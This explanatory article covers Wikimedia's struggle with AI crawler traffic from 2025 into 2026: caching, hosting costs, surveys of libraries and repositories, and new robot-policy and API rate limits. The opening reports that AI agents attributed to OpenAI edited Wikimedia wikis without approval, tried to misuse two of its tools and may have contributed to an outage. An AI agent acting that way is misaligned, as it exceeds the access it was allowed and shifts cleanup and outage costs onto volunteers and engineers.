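# Wikimedia and AI traffic, from the 2025 crawler warnings to the 2026 complaint about OpenAI agents

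## How Wikimedia serves readers, programs and editors

The Wikimedia Foundation is a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that hosts Wikipedia and about a dozen related projects. Since April 2025 it has complained publicly about the load that AI companies' programs put on its servers. The first complaints concerned crawlers, programs that fetch web pages or files in bulk by following links or lists (also called scrapers when the fetching is unwelcome). The later complaints concerned AI agents, programs built on a language model that choose their own steps towards a task and can act on websites as well as read them. On 5 October 2026 the Foundation reported on agents that it attributes to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It said the agents had edited its wikis, tried to misuse two of its tools and sent traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May (summarised in Greig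 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*, for the news site The Record). OpenAI says it has been unable to confirm the link to the outage.

Jimmy Wales, who started Wikipedia with Larry Sanger in 2001, set up the Foundation in June 2003 as a charity that could pay for the servers. Many early editors disliked the idea of advertising, and the sites still carry none. Most of the Foundation's money comes from millions of small donations, with some from grants and a paid data service. In 2026 it took in about $207.5 million and spent about $208.5 million, so it has no obvious surplus to cover an unplanned server bill.

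The Wikimedia Foundation's roughly 650 staff and contractors run the machines, write the software and raise the funds. Volunteers, about 277,000 in 2024, write the encyclopedia and settle most of the rules about what may go on a page and which automated accounts may edit. Overloaded servers are therefore mainly a problem for paid engineers, while volunteers are the first to deal with a program's bad edits.

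Three of Wikimedia's projects are relevant here. Wikipedia has more than 67 million articles in some 300 languages. Wikimedia Commons is a shared library of images, videos and sound recordings that supplies the pictures for Wikipedia's articles. It held 144 million files in early 2025. Wikidata is a database of facts, such as dates, places, people and the links between them, that programs can use directly.

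### What one request costs

The Foundation runs two core data centres in the United States, which hold all the data, and five smaller caching sites, the newest in São Paulo. The caching sites keep copies of popular pages near readers, so the central servers don't have to build each page again. One of the Foundation's engineers described this setup in *Running Wikipedia on bare metal*, a talk at the FOSDEM software conference in 2026. In total, a little over 2,200 servers handle about 25 billion page views a month. The Foundation owns the machines, partly for privacy and partly to save money. The engineer admitted that this can make capacity planning "a nightmare".

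Suppose a reader in Lisbon opens the article on the current pope. The network sends the request to a nearby caching site. A server there decrypts it, checks that the sender is not making too many requests, and looks for the page first in memory, which holds the most popular items, and then on disk. It finds a copy and sends it without involving any other machine. Caching sites like this one, at the edge of the network, answer more than 90% of all requests from their own copies. These copies can be fairly old. Slides by Mouzeli (2025) for a conference of reliability engineers show the technical headers of a page that had been in a cache for about 17 hours.

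The same reader then opens an article on a minor nineteenth-century botanist that nobody in the region has viewed for weeks. The caching site has no copy in memory or on disk, so it forwards the request to a core data centre. There MediaWiki, the software behind all the wikis, first checks some internal caches for pieces it can reuse. It reads whatever is missing from the databases, where about 270 servers handle some 600,000 queries a second. It then assembles the page and sends it back, and the caching site keeps a copy for the next reader.

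Human readers tend to look up the same topics, so a page stored for one reader can usually be served to the next, and Wikimedia's system is built around that habit. When the Vatican announced the election of Pope Leo XIV on 8 May 2025, requests peaked at 800,000 a second, about six times the normal rate. The sites stayed up, even though big news is hard to cache. As Petrillo and Müller point out in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, editors keep changing the article that everyone is reading, and each change makes the stored copy stale.

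Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that crawlers "bulk read" large numbers of pages, including ones that people rarely visit, and so send a much larger share of their requests through to the core than human readers do. The copies these requests leave in the cache may never be used.

According to the FOSDEM talk, if the Foundation kept a copy of everything in every location, it would spend its effort refreshing copies that nobody nearby wanted. A page exists in many versions, for phones and desktops and in different languages and formats, and edits keep making the copies out of date. Readers in different regions also want different pages.

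The public Wikidata Query Service answers structured questions about the facts stored in Wikidata. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) lists researchers, librarians and developers among the service's users. A librarian might ask for every woman born in Vienna before 1900 who worked as a chemist and whose papers are now in a public archive. No page holds that list, so the database has to find the people who meet each condition and then work out who meets all of them. It does this on a separate copy of the data, which must also be kept up to date with new edits to Wikidata.

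Some database queries take much more work than others. Looking up one chemist's date of birth requires reading only a few records, but a broad or poorly written query can require reading millions, even if the query is short. Storing answers for reuse helps less than it does with web pages, because two people seldom ask exactly the same thing.

The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to load. According to the Foundation's October 2026 statement, as Greig relays it, OpenAI's agents crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. Although there were fewer queries, they could easily have caused more load than the page crawls.

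### How programs take the content

A program that wants Wikimedia's content has several ways to get it:

- It can fetch ordinary web pages, as a browser does. This needs no preparation and works on any website, which is why crawlers favour it.
- It can use an API, an address at which programs, not people, request data from a site. The reply is tidier than a web page and leaves out menus and layout.
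- It can download everything at once. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page offers a complete copy of the text of every public wiki, in files that editors call dumps.
- It can send questions to the Wikidata Query Service and take only the facts that match.
- Its operator can pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service that the Foundation launched in October 2021 for companies that need large amounts of data quickly and reliably.

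For anyone who wants the bulk of the text, the downloads put by far the least load on the servers, since the Foundation prepares the files once and they replace millions of separate page requests. But in April 2025 HaeB, a volunteer who works on Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*, pointed out under its reprint of the article by Mueller and colleagues that the Foundation had offered no public bulk download of Commons media files for over a decade. People who wanted those images in quantity had no approved way to download them all at once.

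All this copying is legal in principle. Most Wikipedia text carries a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and even sell it if they credit the source and release their adaptations on the same terms. But the licence doesn't entitle anyone to use the servers that deliver the text, or to fetch it as fast as they like. Mueller and colleagues summarise the Foundation's position as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not".

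HaeB objected that the two are harder to separate than the slogan suggests. The Foundation's guiding principles support a "right to fork", meaning anyone may copy a whole project and run it elsewhere, whatever their motive. Editors value this right as a check on the Foundation, and HaeB thinks the threat of a walkout is a large part of why Wikipedia has no advertisements. The right is of little use if the Foundation shuts down mass downloading without offering an alternative.

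Birgit Mueller, who co-wrote the article, replied in the same discussion. She agreed that a bulk download of Commons could help researchers and developers, but doubted that it would do much about companies, which tend to want one tool that works on every website. She said crawlers were already scraping material available through the downloads or Enterprise. Jonathan Tweed, also on the Foundation's staff, wrote that the Foundation never intended to block all image downloads. HaeB's point is a good argument against a total block, but Mueller's observation suggests that better downloads alone would not reduce the traffic.

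### Labels and limits

Websites have a few old and fairly weak ways to manage automated visitors. One is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner asks crawlers to stay out of certain parts of the site. Crawlers can ignore the request, and Petrillo and Müller report that some do.

The user agent is a label that a program sends with each request to identify itself. The term has nothing to do with AI agents. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Access policy* asks for the program's name and version and contact details, such as an email address, so that an engineer who spots a problem can write to someone. The Foundation may block programs that send no label. False labels are harder to deal with because anyone can enter another company's name, so blocking based on the label alone can block the wrong party.

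A rate limit is a cap on how many requests one client may make in a given time. The download servers also limit simultaneous connections to three per internet address. Under the *Robot policy* on Wikitech, the Foundation's technical wiki, the Foundation may first slow down a program that breaks the rules, giving an explanation and directions for requesting a higher quota. It may block programs that repeatedly try to get round the limits or that threaten the stability of the sites.

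The Wikimedia Foundation's API guidelines place responsibility on the "operator", defined as any person who deploys software that causes the APIs to be called, and forbid operators to circumvent a limit. This definition fits an AI agent less well than a script that does what its author wrote, because the person who starts the agent may not know which sites it will visit or how often. Under the guidelines' wording, that person would still be the operator.

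### Who may edit, and which programs

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages without an account or permission, and the change normally appears at once. Volunteers mostly catch bad edits afterwards, by looking through recent changes. Any of them can undo a bad edit, because the software keeps every earlier version of a page. Administrators, who are experienced editors chosen by the community, can also lock a page or block an account. The English edition has a little over 800 administrators. Newcomers can practise in a sandbox, a page for test edits that is not part of any article.

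Volunteers can keep up with human edits because people edit slowly, but a program can make changes much faster than volunteers can read them. Automated editing accounts, which Wikipedians call bots, therefore need permission. Each language edition can set its own rules. The English edition's bot policy requires the operator to register a separate account with a name that shows it is a bot, and to file a public request stating precisely what the bot will do. The operator must also show that the task is harmless and useful, doesn't waste resources, and is something other editors want done.

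The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, then usually allows a short trial, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task and the account receives a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. Accounts with bot rights on any wiki are also exempt from the request limits that the Foundation announced in March 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026).

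Approval covers only the one task. A completely new task usually needs a new request, and the operator remains responsible for any damage. Even an approved bot should not normally exceed twenty edits a minute without explicit permission. Headbomb, an editor whom the policy quotes, compares approval to a driving licence, which even good drivers need and which does not entitle them to run people over. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot on sight.

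An operator may test a bot without approval if it makes very few edits and stays on test pages such as the sandbox, or if it edits only the operator's own user pages and disrupts nothing. An unapproved program that writes in a sandbox may therefore comply with the bot policy, depending on how much it writes and whether it is testing anything.

The policy also keeps unsupervised bots from most work that requires judgement. For example, they should not correct spelling, because a program cannot reliably tell a mistake from a quotation or a deliberate variant. Volunteers wrote these rules with fairly simple programs in mind, whose owners could describe on an application form every kind of edit they would make. This is difficult to do for an AI agent that decides its next step as it goes.

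Editors also rely on tools that are separate from the articles. Etherpad, which the Foundation hosts for the community, is a notepad that several people can write in at once. The citation tool gathers a source's details, such as its title and author, so that editors do not have to type out the reference by hand.

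## April 2025: the warning about crawlers and bandwidth

The Foundation published its first detailed account of the problem on 1 April 2025, on its community blog, Diff. In it, Mueller and colleagues wrote that demand for Wikimedia's content had grown quickly since the start of 2024 and that scrapers accounted for most of the growth. Many of these scrapers were collecting training data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

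Companies had copied Wikipedia for years before April 2025. Search engines rely on it heavily, but their results also send people to the site, and some of those people become editors. Mueller and colleagues complain that companies that began using the content more recently mostly take it without giving enough credit, so the Foundation serves the traffic and gets little in return.

The new traffic used up bandwidth, the amount of data a network connection can carry each second, and made more work for the computers in the Foundation's core data centres. A program that downloads photographs mostly uses bandwidth, while one that reads thousands of old articles may use little bandwidth but still keep those computers busy.

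### Bandwidth and the Carter video

Wikimedia's bandwidth use for multimedia downloads grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, or about 38% a year at a steady rate. The Foundation repeated the 50% figure in October 2026. Mueller and colleagues attributed the growth largely to programs that scrape images from Wikimedia Commons to feed AI models, rather than to human readers.

The warning illustrates the danger with an event from December 2024. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died, his page on the English Wikipedia received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could manage. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's connections to the internet were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Site reliability engineers noticed the surge and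 moved traffic to other routes.

People, not bots, caused this surge. Mueller and colleagues argue that it should have been harmless, because the Foundation keeps spare capacity for big news events, but scrapers had been using up that capacity. Suppose a connection can carry 110 units of traffic and normally carries 40. A popular video adds 60, and the total of 100 still fits. If scrapers have raised the normal level to 60, the same video brings the total to 120, which is more than the connection can carry.

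Those numbers are invented, since Mueller and colleagues don't report how full the connections were before the video became popular, or how much of that traffic came from bots. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the Foundation can check whether the connections would have filled up without the scrapers. The engineers' remedy also shows that the shortage was local, since other routes still had room.

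### Why a crawler's page view costs more

Because crawlers request so many rarely read pages, more of their requests miss the caches and reach the core. The Foundation's engineers noticed how large this effect was while migrating some of their systems. Most web pages include small JavaScript programs, which browsers run automatically and simple crawlers usually ignore. Only a fraction of the expensive traffic reaching the core came from clients that ran these programs. After a closer look, the engineers concluded that bots sent at least 65% of that traffic, although they made only about 35% of all page views.

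Whether a visitor runs JavaScript is a useful clue for telling people from crawlers, but this test misses crawlers that run a full browser and wrongly flags people who have turned JavaScript off. Mueller and colleagues do not explain what else the engineers checked.

The two percentages allow a rough estimate of how much more likely a bot's page view is to reach the core than a person's. Bots send 65/35 times as many requests to the core as people do, but make only 35/65 times as many page views. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 3.4. The table works this through for 1,000 page views, assuming that 100 of them reach the core, though any other number would give the same result.

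| Visitors | Page views | Views that reach the core | Share that reaches the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 350 | 65 | 18.6% |
| People | 650 | 35 | 5.4% |

This calculation assumes that all the expensive requests are page views, which may not be true. Wikimedia staff described the figures slightly differently in slides for a 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. According to the slides, the 65% comes from bots "using all available access points", which presumably includes the APIs, whereas the 35% is a share of page views only. An API request can be expensive without being a page view. If 15 of the 65 bot requests in the table were API requests, the ratio would fall to about 2.7.

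Bots mistaken for people could also change the ratio. If bots actually made 45% of page views and sent 65% of the expensive traffic, the ratio would be about 2.3. But the engineers found that bots sent "at least" 65% of that traffic. If the true share were 70%, and bots made 35% of page views, the ratio would be about 4.3. It seems safe to conclude that a bot's page view is more likely to be expensive than a person's, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

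The ratio of 3.4 also does not mean that the average bot page view takes 3.4 times the resources of a human one. Most bot page views in the table still come from a cache, which takes few resources. If a request to the core takes ten times the resources of one answered from a cache, the average bot page view takes about 1.8 times the resources of the average human one. The Foundation has not published the actual difference in resource use.

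Mueller and colleagues found that crawlers were also scraping the Foundation's bug tracker and the site where its programmers review each other's code. Engineers need these tools to fix problems, including those that crawlers cause.

### Who was crawling, and whether they had an alternative

Mueller and colleagues don't name any company, separate AI developers from other scrapers, or estimate how many operators there were. In the discussion under *The Signpost*'s reprint, Birgit Mueller added only that the 65% was the sum of bot traffic across all the projects, not a figure for Commons.

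Smallbones, another *Signpost* contributor, asked in the same discussion whether the same bots were coming back day after day, and whether they would eventually have enough. Volunteers have built up Commons over about twenty years, so only a small part of it can be new in any given month, and an operator who had copied it once would have little left to fetch. Nobody gave a direct answer. The steady growth in bandwidth could mean that new operators kept arriving or that old ones kept downloading the same files. If repeated downloads caused most of the growth, better coordination could have removed much of the load without depriving anyone of data.

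Some observers blamed only the crawlers' operators. Six days after the Diff post, for example, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that there was "really no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia when the Foundation offers so many bulk downloads (Willison, 2025). He is right about text, but HaeB's objection applies to images, which have no bulk download.

HaeB also found evidence that the Foundation had anticipated the demand. In 2023 a member of its research department was preparing two sets of image data for AI developers. In April 2024 the Foundation put the work aside, partly because it had no good way to host such large files, and estimated that a solution would take 12 to 18 months. Half a year later it put the task on hold until a new AI strategy was ready, and that strategy was late. A download would not have satisfied every scraper, as Mueller pointed out, but the Foundation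 missed a chance to learn how many it would satisfy.

Giuseppe Lavagetto, one of the blog post's three authors, announced changes to the Foundation's robot policy on 8 April 2025, a week after the post appeared. The new version recommended bulk downloads where possible. It also limited operators to two simultaneous connections to the media servers and a total download speed of 25 megabits a second.

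HaeB suggested working out what the limit would mean for someone copying all of Commons. At 25 megabits a second, a program can fetch about 270 gigabytes a day, or just under 100 terabytes a year. It could copy all 144 million files within a year only if they averaged less than 0.7 megabytes. A photograph from a modern phone is usually several times that size, so a complete copy would take years. The limit is generous for a researcher who needs a few thousand pictures, but it gives a company that wants everything little reason to comply. Mueller said that the Foundation would allow some exceptions and refer other heavy users to its paid service.

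Stricter limits could also affect Wikimedia's own volunteers. At the Wikimedia hackathon in May 2025, a presenter asked the audience who used crawlers in their projects. Between 15 and 25 people raised their hands, according to the notes in Wikimedia's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*. By then, the Foundation had formed a working group to look for a more systematic response than blocking crawlers one at a time.

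### What the traffic cost

Mueller and colleagues call the bot traffic expensive but give no dollar amount. Readers of the Foundation's accounts have found this hard to reconcile with how little it spends on hosting. The Wikimedia Foundation (2023) reported $3,120,819 for internet hosting in the year to June 2023. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the following year, which the accounting firm KPMG audited, list $3,116,445, about 1.7% of operating expenses of $178.5 million. Hosting costs had not risen, although multimedia traffic had been growing for the last six months of that year.

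In the year to June 2025 the hosting bill rose to about $3.5 million. Even if crawlers caused the whole increase of roughly $0.4 million, that would be only about 0.2% of the Foundation's spending the year before. The Foundation could also afford it. Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025) reported in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* that its income that year was the highest ever. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) listed net assets of $296.6 million at the end of that year in its US tax filing.

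The hosting figure excludes the servers, which the Foundation owns. Their cost appears in the accounts as depreciation, the yearly loss in value of things it has bought. Depreciation and amortisation came to $4.2 million in the year to June 2024. Even adding all of it to hosting gives only $7.3 million, or about 4% of operating expenses. That total overstates the cost of servers and connections, because the $4.2 million also covers laptops, furniture and software.

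The better argument for the Foundation is that its engineers' time and spare capacity are scarce. Salaries and benefits cost $106.8 million in the year to June 2024, about 60% of operating expenses. An engineer earns the same whether they spend a day blocking crawlers or improving the site, so the time lost to crawlers would not show up in the accounts. Mueller and colleagues write that non-human traffic takes up a significant amount of time and resources, and that the reliability team constantly has to block crawlers before readers notice a problem. They do not say how many hours or incidents this involves.

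Spare capacity is also hard to buy at short notice. When the Carter video filled the connections, the engineers had to fix the problem using the equipment they already had. The Foundation has to plan years ahead, since it expects data-centre equipment to last five years. If multimedia traffic kept growing by 50% every fifteen months, it would be about five times as heavy by the time a new server was due for replacement. Growth may well slow before then, but the Foundation has to decide how much to buy without knowing whether it will.

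So the accounts are good evidence that crawlers did not put the Foundation at risk of bankruptcy in 2025, but they are a poor guide to how much work the crawlers caused. The Foundation has published too little about that work for anyone else to estimate it.

### Libraries, archives and open-source projects

Other organisations that put large collections online were having similar trouble. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* presents a survey by the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works on open access to galleries, libraries, archives and museums. In April 2025 the lab sent a short questionnaire to mailing lists for people who run such collections. It received 43 responses from Europe, North America and Oceania, including from large national institutions and small community organisations. It then held nine interviews live and eight by email.

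Of the 43 respondents, 39 had seen traffic rise in recent years. Of those, 27 attributed the increase at least partly to bots, seven thought bots might be responsible, three did not blame bots, and two could not tell. Thirty-two of the 43 were actively trying to keep bots out.

These figures do not show how common the problem was among collections in general. Weinberg warns of a strong response bias, because people whose sites had crashed were more likely to answer. Respondents often had to guess where their traffic came from. Many had never counted bots before, and some popular analytics tools exclude known bots by default. One institution recorded a million visits in March 2025 and cut the figure to 125,000 after removing suspected bots. Some respondents saw bots on their sites but noticed no harm.

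One collection normally received about 500 visits a day, but roughly once a month the number jumped to around 10,000. At another, the load on a server rose from under 25% to 100% in a few minutes. The staff restarted the server, but the load went straight back to 100% because the bots were still active, though they left within the hour.

The University of North Carolina's library had a problem much like Wikimedia's with unpopular pages. Its catalogue received about 15 searches combining "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, then 11,329 on 4 December alone. Hardly any people wanted those results, so storing popular answers in advance would not have helped much.

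The main burden on respondents was extra work for staff, which is also what the Foundation describes. Almost all reported spending more staff time on bots, whether dealing with a crash or trying to measure the traffic. Some also had higher bills. One company that hosts collections for other institutions had raised its fees by 10%.

Weinberg found no sign that bots preferred openly licensed collections to restricted ones. The lack of a bulk download, which HaeB criticized the Foundation for, may have made the load on Commons worse, but it can't be the whole explanation if crawlers were overwhelming unrelated collections at the same time.

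A second survey produced a similar result for repositories, the online archives where universities and research institutes store papers and data. Shearer and Walk (2025), in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, collected 66 responses in April 2025 for the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR). Twenty-two came from Canada and the United States, 22 from Europe, nine from Latin America, and most of the rest from Asia, Australasia and Africa. More than 90% of respondents encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week, and many had suffered disruptions, according to the trade news service Knowledgespeak. COAR surveyed its own members, who could choose whether to answer, so the sample has much the same weakness as Weinberg's.

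Some repositories responded by restricting all automated access, and a few accidentally shut out services they wanted to keep, such as the indexes that help researchers find papers. Weinberg's respondents reported similar accidents. One collection's protection service misclassified a school as a bot and blocked it, and the collection could not restore the school's access.

For open-source software projects, the evidence comes mainly from developers' own accounts. Wikimedia's staff presented their figures at a 2025 IETF meeting, where the session's introduction listed several of these accounts. In one from March 2025, developers said that AI crawlers made up most of their traffic and that they had blocked entire countries to keep their sites running. Such accounts show that the trouble extended beyond libraries and encyclopedias, but not what share of projects had it.

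The problem continued into 2026. In January, COAR launched a website that describes ways to limit bots and how well each one works. Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots* passed on the announcement to librarians, including the main conclusion that there is no "silver bullet" and that repositories will have to keep dealing with this traffic. In June, OpenAIRE's *Addressing the Impact of AI Bots on Repositories* (2026) announced a new working group of repository managers, technical experts and policy specialists, and described the increase in automated access as unprecedented.

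## Mid-2025 to early 2026: counting bots, limiting them and selling access

In May 2025 the Foundation's traffic counts showed a surge of human readers, most of them apparently in Brazil. Staff investigated, improved the system that separates people from bots, and recounted the traffic from March to August. According to the Foundation's announcement, quoted by NDTV, much of the surge in May and June came from "bots that were built to evade detection".

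Marshall Miller of the Foundation reported the result in October. With the disguised bots excluded, human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Until the recount, human visits had seemed to be holding up despite the spread of generative AI, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*.

### What the 8% fall measures

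Miller blamed generative AI and social media for changing how people look for information. In the passage FlowingData reproduces, he adds that search engines now show answers to many questions directly, often using material from Wikipedia. Someone who wants to know when a bridge opened can read the date above the search results without visiting the article.

This is plausible, because Wikipedia depends heavily on search. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft annual plan for 2026–27 says nearly 90% of visitors have historically arrived through Google, so even a modest drop in clicks would show up in the total. The plan also reports that visits from Google are falling, and calls the change structural. But the total alone doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI summaries and how much to social media or a quieter year for news. The summer of 2024 had the Olympics and a US presidential campaign,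 both of which send people to Wikipedia.

The size of the fall is uncertain too. The Foundation's chart, which Computing reprinted, covers human page views since September 2021, but according to its caption the figures are revised only from April 2025. The 2024 figures therefore probably come from the older system, which was easier for bots to evade. If that system counted 100 page views in 2024, three of them from disguised bots, and the new one counted 92 a year later, the real fall would be from 97 to 92, or about 5%. If eight of the 100 came from bots, there would be no fall. But if the new system still counts many bots as people, the real fall could be larger than 8%.

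Outsiders can't settle this because the Wikimedia Foundation keeps its methods private. Its public bug tracker task, *Work on client-side Bot Detection*, gives almost no details, though interested readers can request a design document. The secrecy is reasonable, since scrapers could learn from a published test what they had to pass.

The Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion page views in 2025 by crawlers, AI bots and other programs that the system recognised as bots. It also found that people viewed Wikipedia's articles about 508 million times a day on average over the past decade, or some 185 billion times a year. If human views in 2025 were near that average, bots made about 32% of all views, close to the 35% in the April warning.

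The Foundation worries about human page views because readers become editors and donors. According to the draft plan, an estimated 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month and 7.7 million donate, or roughly one in 200. If donors declined in proportion to page views, an 8% fall would mean about 600,000 fewer donors. No such decline was obvious by June 2025, when the Foundation ended its fiscal year with record income.

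### How fast a program may read

The Wikimedia Foundation made automated traffic one of its main technical concerns in its plan for the year from July 2025. Its *MediaWiki Product Insights/Responsible Reuse* lists four areas of work: getting developers to identify themselves, improving the APIs, setting out how reusers should credit Wikimedia, and combating scraping. The draft plan's targets were to cut scrapers' requests by 20% and their bandwidth use by 30%.

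In April 2025 the Foundation revised its robot policy, which defined reasonable use for bot operators, for the first time since 2009. Programs can request articles and other data through the REST API and the Action API, among other ways. The limits given here are from the version of the policy on Wikitech in December 2025.

| What the program uses | Requests at the same time | Speed |
|---|---|---|
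| Ordinary web pages | Fewer than 10 | Below 20 requests a second |
| REST API | Fewer than 5 | Below 10 requests a second |
| Action API, not logged in | 1 | Below 5 requests a second |
| Action API, logged in | 3 | 10 requests a second |
| Images, video and sound | 2 | 25 megabits a second |
| Bug tracker, code review and similar sites | 1 | A pause of at least 1 second between requests |

Each limit covers all of Wikimedia's sites together, so an operator doesn't get a separate allowance for each language edition. Programs on Toolforge, where the Foundation hosts volunteers' tools, are exempt unless they threaten the sites' stability.

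The policy is fairly generous for text but less so for images. At 20 pages a second, a crawler could fetch about 1.7 million pages a day and all 67 million Wikipedia articles in about 39 days. At the hackathon in May 2025, according to Wikimedia's notes, someone from Wikimedia Finland said that the group had once downloaded all of Commons for a research project and needed to do so again. It expected the download of about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, to take three months. At 25 megabits a second, it would take ten years.

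The presenters suggested that people with such projects write to the Foundation for help. Someone asked whether the robot policy was legally enforceable. The answer was yes, though it probably depended on the country.

### Enforcing the user-agent rule

The Wikimedia Foundation can enforce a limit on each operator only if it can tell operators apart. It had long required programs to identify themselves in their user agent, but its engineers admitted in *Block traffic from user-agents not honoring our policy* that they had been "exceedingly liberal" about this rule. In August 2025 they began to enforce it in steps.

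From 11 August, a program with no label could make one request a second from each internet address, and the engineers planned to block such programs completely a week later. Many other programs send the default label of the software library they use, which names the library but not the person responsible. The engineers planned to allow these programs five requests a second from 11 August, one from 18 August and none from 25 August. Curl and wget, two common download tools, faced slower speeds but no complete block.

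Other websites that run MediaWiki had until 1 September. The engineers conceded they could not yet block this traffic completely, because MediaWiki itself sent a label that broke the policy, and site owners could not change it.

The Foundation's own systems were among the first affected. Staff reported in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Cannot update CI Jenkins jobs* that they could not update the system that tests new software. Contributors could not log in to Diff, the blog that had published the April warning, until engineers gave it a temporary exemption. In a bug report to the Wikimedia Foundation (2025), users of Lingua Libre, a project that records word pronunciations, said they could not log in either.

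The Android app for Commons had long sent a proper label, but only from one of the two parts of its code that fetch data. Danis, a co-author of the April warning, found the gap and drafted a fix. People using OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data, had more trouble finding out what was wrong, because the program could not interpret the servers' plain-text refusal and never showed them the explanation.

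In January 2026 someone reported to the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) that the servers were rejecting requests from Xqbot, an established bot on the German Wikipedia. The label on its requests gave the bot's name and home wiki, which was enough for a Wikipedian to find the owner, but not the email address or specific web address that the policy requires. Someone replied to the report that adding either should raise the bot's limit.

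Most of these programs were harmless, and most of the faults were easy to fix once found. The rule is less useful against scrapers that disguise their identity. According to the Foundation's page on responsible reuse, these scrapers increasingly send their traffic through home internet connections to look like ordinary readers. A strict label check doesn't stop a program that passes for a browser, but it does filter out careless traffic, so engineers have less to examine.

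### The query service in January 2026

The rule caused a harder problem for the Wikidata Query Service. Some researchers write queries that combine Wikidata with another database, such as a Swedish one about archaeological sites. The researcher sends the query to the other database, whose software then requests the missing facts from Wikidata. That software often couldn't send a proper label, whatever the researcher did.

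The Wikimedia Foundation's *Find a solution for SPARQL federation that is blocked* records that engineers exempted the whole service while its users sorted this out. They planned to end the exemption at the start of 2026, then postponed the end to 18 February. After it ended, a newcomer to Wikidata reported that queries written the year before had stopped working. Adding a label to the script did not help, because the label had to come from the database server. A newer version of the server's software solved the problem.

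In January, before the exemption ended, a scraper overloaded the service, starting at about 10:00 UTC. At the worst point, most queries returned errors. Engineers blocked what looked like bot traffic at around 12:00, and the service recovered. But the number of queries fell so sharply that the engineers realised they were also blocking legitimate users, and they relaxed the block at about 14:10.

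When the scraping resumed, they brought the stricter rule back. This time it blocked a bot that made two requests an hour, and the bot's operator found that it had failed for four hours in a row. The engineer responsible apologised and said that the service had been completely down and the block was hasty. They loosened the rule twice before getting it right. Engineers later faced a similar choice during the outage in May.

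Blocking a bot that made two requests an hour had no benefit, because it couldn't overload anything. But in an emergency engineers have to act before they know which traffic is causing the load, and may have only crude signs to go on. The Wikimedia Foundation's *FY 25/26 WE 5.4.3* describes an attempt to improve on the existing filters, which either trusted a request completely or applied every check to it. The new design added a middle group of known users, such as people who had logged in, so that emergency rules could treat them differently from strangers.

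### Limits on the APIs

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Epic*, a plan for a new system of API limits, describes another weakness of limits based on internet addresses. An operator with a large network of computers can spread its requests over many addresses and keep each one under the limit. Everyone on a college campus may share a handful of addresses, as may the customers of some internet providers, especially in the global south, so a limit low enough to stop a scraper may also block these users.

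The plan therefore called for a separate allowance for each user. Requests would count against it according to how long the servers spent on them, and those that a cache could answer would not count. This would reflect the load better than the number of requests.

The Foundation announced the new limits on 2 March 2026 and planned to introduce them over that month and the next. Its announcement, which Wikimedia Phabricator reproduces, says that around 33% of API requests came from unidentified sources. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* (2026) gave these figures that spring:

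- 500 requests an hour for a program identifiable only by its internet address, or about one every seven seconds.
- 1,000 an hour for someone using a browser without logging in. Features such as the search bar and the previews that pop up over links make API requests in the background.
- 10,000 an hour for a bot that logs in but does not have community approval.

The Foundation had not yet set numbers for the other groups. Programs that sent a proper label without logging in would have a "low" limit, while approved bots and clients the Foundation knew well would have a "very high" limit or none. It described all the limits as experimental.

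Even for programs that logged in, the new cap of 10,000 requests an hour was 72% lower than the rate in the December robot policy, which was ten requests a second, or 36,000 an hour if sustained. The Foundation had also reversed its advice on logging in. It used to discourage this because caches can answer more requests when programs are anonymous, but now it wanted to know who was making the requests.

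Setting up a login takes some work. On Wikitech-l (2026), the mailing list for Wikimedia's developers, a volunteer objected that adding the Foundation's preferred login method to a bot and a small script would take a lot of reading. A respondent said that older methods would still work with an adjustment and promised better documentation, but added that the limits could not wait for it because of the pressure from automated traffic.

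The limits might also just move scrapers between web pages and the APIs. In their plan, the engineers predicted that restricting web scraping would drive scrapers to the APIs, which was one reason for limiting both. Strict API limits could also drive them back to ordinary web pages, where it is harder to tell a program from a human reader.

### A free dataset, an appeal and paying customers

The Foundation also tried to make scraping less attractive. In April 2025 Wikimedia Enterprise released a free dataset on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where data scientists share material. It contained English and French Wikipedia articles divided into parts such as summaries, sections and the facts from information boxes, so developers didn't have to extract the text from web pages. But it covered only two of some 300 languages. It also linked to images without including the files, so it could do little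 to reduce traffic to Commons.

On 10 November 2025 the Foundation appealed directly to AI developers to credit the people whose work they used and to get the content through Enterprise (Perez, 2025, *Wikipedia urges AI companies to use its paid API, and stop scraping*). AlternativeTo's *Wikimedia urges AI firms to stop scraping its content* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies contacted, without making clear who contacted them, and says that none had commented publicly.

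The appeal asked for both credit and payment, but the licence on Wikipedia's text requires only credit. The Foundation can't charge companies for text they have already copied or can get from the free downloads.

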